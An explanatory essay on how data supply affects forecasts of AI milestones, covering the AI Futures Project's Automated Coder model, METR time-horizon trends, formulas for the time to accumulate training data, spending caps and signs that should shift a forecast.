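The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model that predicts when a leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group published a simple version based on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put current uplift at 2, so AI adds 1 to an engineer's normal speed of 1. He estimated that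 this added speed doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The added speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

The full model also includes changes in compute, staff and the automation of research. It has no data term, and implicitly assumes that progress in data stays proportional to progress in algorithms. This assumption matters more as AI takes over research. When the model predicts that AI will speed up algorithmic progress, it speeds up data as well, although AIs doing research can't make a factory shift or an animal study go faster.

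Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, give similar dates. But all three extend trends from a period when data was growing quickly, so their agreement isn't evidence that data will continue to grow at that pace.

His colleague Eli Lifland adjusts for data by judgement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he moved his median date for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors in the model and data shortages that it leaves out. He doesn't say how much of the 18 months is due to data. In August he still expected a proper data term to lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. New evidence about AI's abilities can outweigh an adjustment of this size. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward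 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, after three months.

### Counting data twice

The most common mistake is to extend a trend and then adjust it for something the trend already includes. Suppose a forecaster extends METR's curve, reads that data suppliers' sales are doubling, and brings the date forward. Labs were also buying much more data each year while METR was collecting its results, so the forecaster has counted that growth twice. The same mistake can make a timeline too long. Labs have been short of good tasks and graders for years, so the trend already includes the effect of that shortage, and a forecaster who pushes the date back because of it counts it twice.

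A short formula gives the correct adjustment. Let r be the past rate of progress, in doublings of the time horizon per year, and let s be the share of that progress that came from growth in data. If data grew at rate g in the past and will grow at rate g′ in future, the new rate of progress is

r′ = r·[1 + s·(g′/g − 1)].

If g′ equals g, the forecast doesn't change, however fast data is growing. The table shows forecasts for a model that starts with a 16-hour time horizon, the longest METR thinks its tests can measure reliably. It uses METR's 131-day doubling time and assumes that data accounted for 30% of past progress.

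| Future growth in data | Horizon doubles every | Time to reach a working month (167 hours) | Time to reach a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Half as fast | 154 days | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| None | 187 days | 1.7 years | 3.6 years |

Nobody knows the true share, and 30% could be too low, because better datasets saved more compute than better training methods did in Patel and Han's experiments with small models. The choice of trend matters at least as much. With METR's longer-run doubling time of 197 days, the working year would take 3.7 years to reach even if data kept growing as before, which is a bigger change than stopping all growth in data would make.

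Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made this kind of adjustment for compute. In their model, compute drives both training and the discovery of better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. When they added human researchers to the model, the reduction was about 45%. They then applied OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which slows towards the end of the decade. This moved the forecast for a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

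Their model also has no data term, so some of the effect it attributes to compute may come from data. To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from the same family. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so only the number of parameters increased, and the gains in time horizon shrank at the largest sizes. When the researchers corrected for this imbalance between parameters and data, a single straight-line trend explained 95% of the variation instead of 91%. This is weak evidence, from two families of models, that the usual return to compute depends on data growing too.

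A forecaster should treat a one-time improvement differently from a lasting change in the rate of progress. If a lab acquires an unusually good collection of tasks, it jumps ahead once and then progresses at its old rate. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt equates a fourfold gain in effective compute with about half a year of progress. A collection that provides that gain would therefore bring every later milestone forward by about six months, however distant the milestone.

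### Do better RL environments speed up progress or sustain it?

Greenblatt thought that further improvements in RL environments would mostly keep AI progress on the same trend. He was answering people who believed that labs had scaled up RL using poor environments because they couldn't find enough good ones, and that AI would improve much faster once good ones arrived. He agreed that environments would get better and that this would be important, but he thought better environments had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

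He argues more broadly that a steady trend consists of many separate advances, each of which looks dramatic to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them. So if labs ran out of ways to improve their data and found no other kind of advance to replace them, AI would fall below the trend, even if labs kept all the data they had.

One objection is that labs only recently began to take environments seriously, so the old trend wouldn't include much benefit from them. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Labs have always moved staff and money towards whatever looked most promising, and the trend includes the gains from this. Progress would speed up only if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence for that.

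Another objection is that AI will soon build its own environments. Greenblatt accepts that this could eventually accelerate progress, but expects AI's contribution to increase gradually. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so an AI would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time before it could do most of the work alone. He expected AI to reach that level in about three years and to give people substantial help before then. Coding has followed this pattern so far. AI agents now turn old bug fixes into hundreds of thousands of tasks, but the tests they write still miss many faults.

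Events since 2025 have partly contradicted Greenblatt. METR's recent trend is steeper than its long-run one, and *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to the growth of RL. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of software time horizons that already looked clearly too low by early March. Greenblatt had allowed that RL and reasoning models probably caused somewhat faster progress in 2025, and RL compute grew along with the environments, so these results don't show that better data broke the trend. Still, they show that staying on trend is only a reasonable default, and a forecaster should allow for progress that is faster or slower.

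Depue and Greenblatt are mostly discussing different things, so Depue's claim that data collection directly limits the speed of automation contradicts Greenblatt less than it seems to. Greenblatt is predicting overall progress on software tasks that a computer can check, for which forecasters have years of results. Depue is asking when AI will learn particular jobs, many of which have little data and no record of progress. A forecaster can't assume that a trend in coding accounts for the time needed to collect data on nursing. If Depue is right, a forecast for nursing has to start with how quickly that data can be collected.

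### Estimating a date where there is no trend

A forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Name the milestone precisely. "AI can do accounting" is too vague. "AI prepares a small company's annual accounts, and a qualified reviewer approves 95% of them unchanged" is something people could test.
2. List the domains that the milestone needs. This one needs bookkeeping, tax rules, the use of accounting software, and questions to staff about missing receipts. It doesn't need the ability to win new clients.
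3. For each domain, estimate the data that the model still needs after transfer. If a model would need 300 million hours of recorded work starting from nothing, and its training in related fields is worth 200 million, the target is 100 million.
4. Find the current stock, the yearly flow and the growth of the flow, counting only usable data. If filtering removes 90% of the recordings, both the stock and the flow are a tenth of the advertised figures.
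5. Calculate the time for each domain, and take the slowest one that the milestone can't do without.

Depue proposes a similar exercise for labs. They would catalog the data they have and lack, predict what models will still do badly in 2030, and work backwards to decide what to collect today.

The third step is the hardest, because small differences in a scaling law's exponent lead to very different data targets. If a model's removable error falls in proportion to D^−β, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times as much data. That is about 275 times as much with the exponent of 0.41 that He and colleagues measured for new environments, and about 7,000 times as much with their exponent of 0.26 for new tasks. Small trials in the domain can narrow the range, but a forecaster will often be unsure of the target by a factor of ten or more.

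The fifth step also produces later dates than people tend to expect. Suppose a milestone needs three domains, each with a 70% chance of having enough data by 2030. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 34%. But they are partly linked, because a better learning method or a larger budget would help all three, so the chance for all three should be between 34% and 70%.

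### The time needed to reach a target

Let S0 be the stock of usable data today, S* the target, F0 the current yearly flow, and g the continuous growth rate of the flow. For a flow that doubles every year, g = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and for one that triples, g = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. After t years, the flow is F0·e^(gt). Adding up everything produced until then gives the stock:

S(t) = S0 + F0·(e^(gt) − 1)/g.

Setting S(t) equal to S* and solving for t gives

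t = ln(1 + g(S* − S0)/F0)/g.

If the flow doesn't grow at all, the time is simply (S* − S0)/F0.

As an illustration, suppose people have recorded 1 million usable hours of some kind of work and are adding 5 million a year:

| Yearly flow | Time to 100 million hours | Time to 1 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 19.8 years | 199.8 years |
| Grows by half each year | 5.4 years | 10.9 years |
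| Doubles each year | 3.9 years | 7.1 years |
| Triples each year | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |

Growth in data production affects the timeline far more than the size of the target does. A target ten times higher takes ten times as long to reach if annual production is constant, but only about 3.2 years longer if it doubles each year. The starting stock matters even less, because having ten times as much data today would bring the lower target only about seven weeks closer. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how fast production is growing, and why, before refining the estimate of how much data AI needs.

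A forecaster has to base the growth rate on new production, not on the one-time processing of a backlog, such as the old pull requests used to build the largest collections of coding tasks.

### Spending caps and uncertain targets

Production can't keep doubling forever. In the example, reaching 1 billion hours in 7.1 years requires producing nearly 700 million hours a year by the end. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $105 billion a year, as much as Depue expects all labs to spend on every kind of data in 2030.

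Suppose instead that buyers will pay at most $3 billion a year for this domain, which limits the flow to 20 million hours a year. The flow reaches this cap after two years of doubling, when the stock is about 23 million hours. The remaining 77 million hours take another 3.9 years, so reaching the lower target takes 5.9 years in total, compared with 3.9 without the cap. The higher target takes 51 years, compared with 7.1. Tripling the flow each year until it reached the cap, rather than doubling it, would bring the lower target forward by only four months. Once a cap applies, the size of the target matters again, and so does anything that raises the cap, such as cheaper recording.

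Production may also slow down before it reaches a cap. In an analysis of AI companies' compute, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning and finishing a project, because companies have to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. These delays moved its projected date for a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Data production may have similar delays, for example in training reviewers or making new touch sensors. Nobody has measured these delays across the data industry, so a forecaster might assume that growth slows as production increases.

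A better learning method would shorten the timeline by lowering S*. Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke AI's trend. A rate of one every ten years implies a 26% chance of at least one in any three-year period. Not every breakthrough would save data, so suppose there is a 20% chance that a new method cuts the data needed to a tenth three years from now. The next table combines this with the spending cap, a flow that doubles until it reaches the cap, and three possible targets.

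| Hours needed with today's methods | Probability | Time with today's methods | Time if the new method arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 million | 50% | 5.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 billion | 25% | 51 years | 5.9 years |

The chance of having enough data is 35% within five years and 80% within ten. Without the possible breakthrough, the chances would be 25% and 75%. The forecaster should report these probabilities rather than an average of the dates, which would be misleading because the 51-year case dominates it.

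The result still depends on the formula being roughly right. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allows for this kind of error by lowering his confidence. He got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the group's model, then lowered these to 60% and 80% because of factors the model leaves out. A forecast based on data needs at least as much caution, because developers with enough data may still lack the compute or training methods to use it.

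### Why different kinds of work need separate timelines

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A single date for "human-level AI" hides these differences, and forecasters also need different methods to estimate dates for different kinds of work.

For AI research, the forecaster can start from trends in coding ability and adjust them slightly. The main uncertainty is research taste. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. If this holds up, missing data on taste will delay the automation of AI research less than many people expected. However, the tests used tasks with checkable answers, and choosing a research direction is not such a task.

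For remote office work, it makes more sense to forecast the share of tasks that AI can do each year than a single date, because each occupation has its own target and the last few may take much longer than the first few hundred. As a rough estimate from the formula, recording Forethought's 300 years of experience in every US occupation would take nearly 40 years if labs bought hours only as fast as Mercor does now. If the hours doubled every year, it would take 4.8 years, and by the end labs would be buying the equivalent of about 200,000 people's full-time work. Both figures assume that AI can learn a job from 300 years of examples, but today's models may need far more.

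A forecast for physical work needs a separate calculation for each kind of data. Human video may soon be plentiful, but recordings of touch and of robots recovering from rare mistakes are growing from a much smaller base. If a job depends on these recordings, a forecast based on total hours of video will be too early. Depue's three-year lag for physical work is a reasonable starting guess for simple handling, but he gives no calculation for it, and a forecaster shouldn't use the same lag for packing boxes and repairing lifts.

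In medicine, the forecaster has to add the time it takes for results to appear. If a trial measures outcomes after five years, the 3.9 years in the earlier example become 8.9. Existing records shorten the wait only for treatments already in use, so AI could become good at reading scans or suggesting standard care long before it can predict how patients will respond to a new drug. Epoch AI expects AI to help with desk-based biology research before 2030, but thinks much of today's AI research is unlikely to affect the drugs released in 2030, because trials and approvals take too long.

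### Signs that should change a forecast

A useful sign shows that growth has changed, or that AI needs more or less data than the forecaster assumed. A record data purchase isn't enough, because records are normal in a fast-growing market. These signs should make a forecast earlier:

- Usable data in a necessary domain starts to grow faster than the forecast assumed, for instance tripling each year instead of doubling, and the increase comes from new production.
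- Successful companies begin to let AI developers train on their internal records.
- A frontier-sized model reaches the same ability with a tenth of the specialist data, in a test that also holds compute constant.
- After RL in a few fields, models improve about as much in fields for which labs bought no data.
- AI agents build new kinds of environments and graders without human help, and experts who audit them find few serious faults.

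These signs should make it later:

- Labs spend more on data but get no more tasks that pass their checks, because reviewers are scarce or prices have risen.
- Models keep improving on familiar tasks while their scores in unfamiliar workplaces stop rising, even with more compute.
- RL takes up most of the compute that labs can give it, and progress slows as *METR Time Horizons* predicts. The forecaster should then stop using the steep trend of recent years.
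- Courts, unions or new laws prevent employers from recording staff or selling old records, and suppliers find no substitute.
- Trials in a new domain show little transfer from existing training, which means that S* is higher than the forecaster thought.
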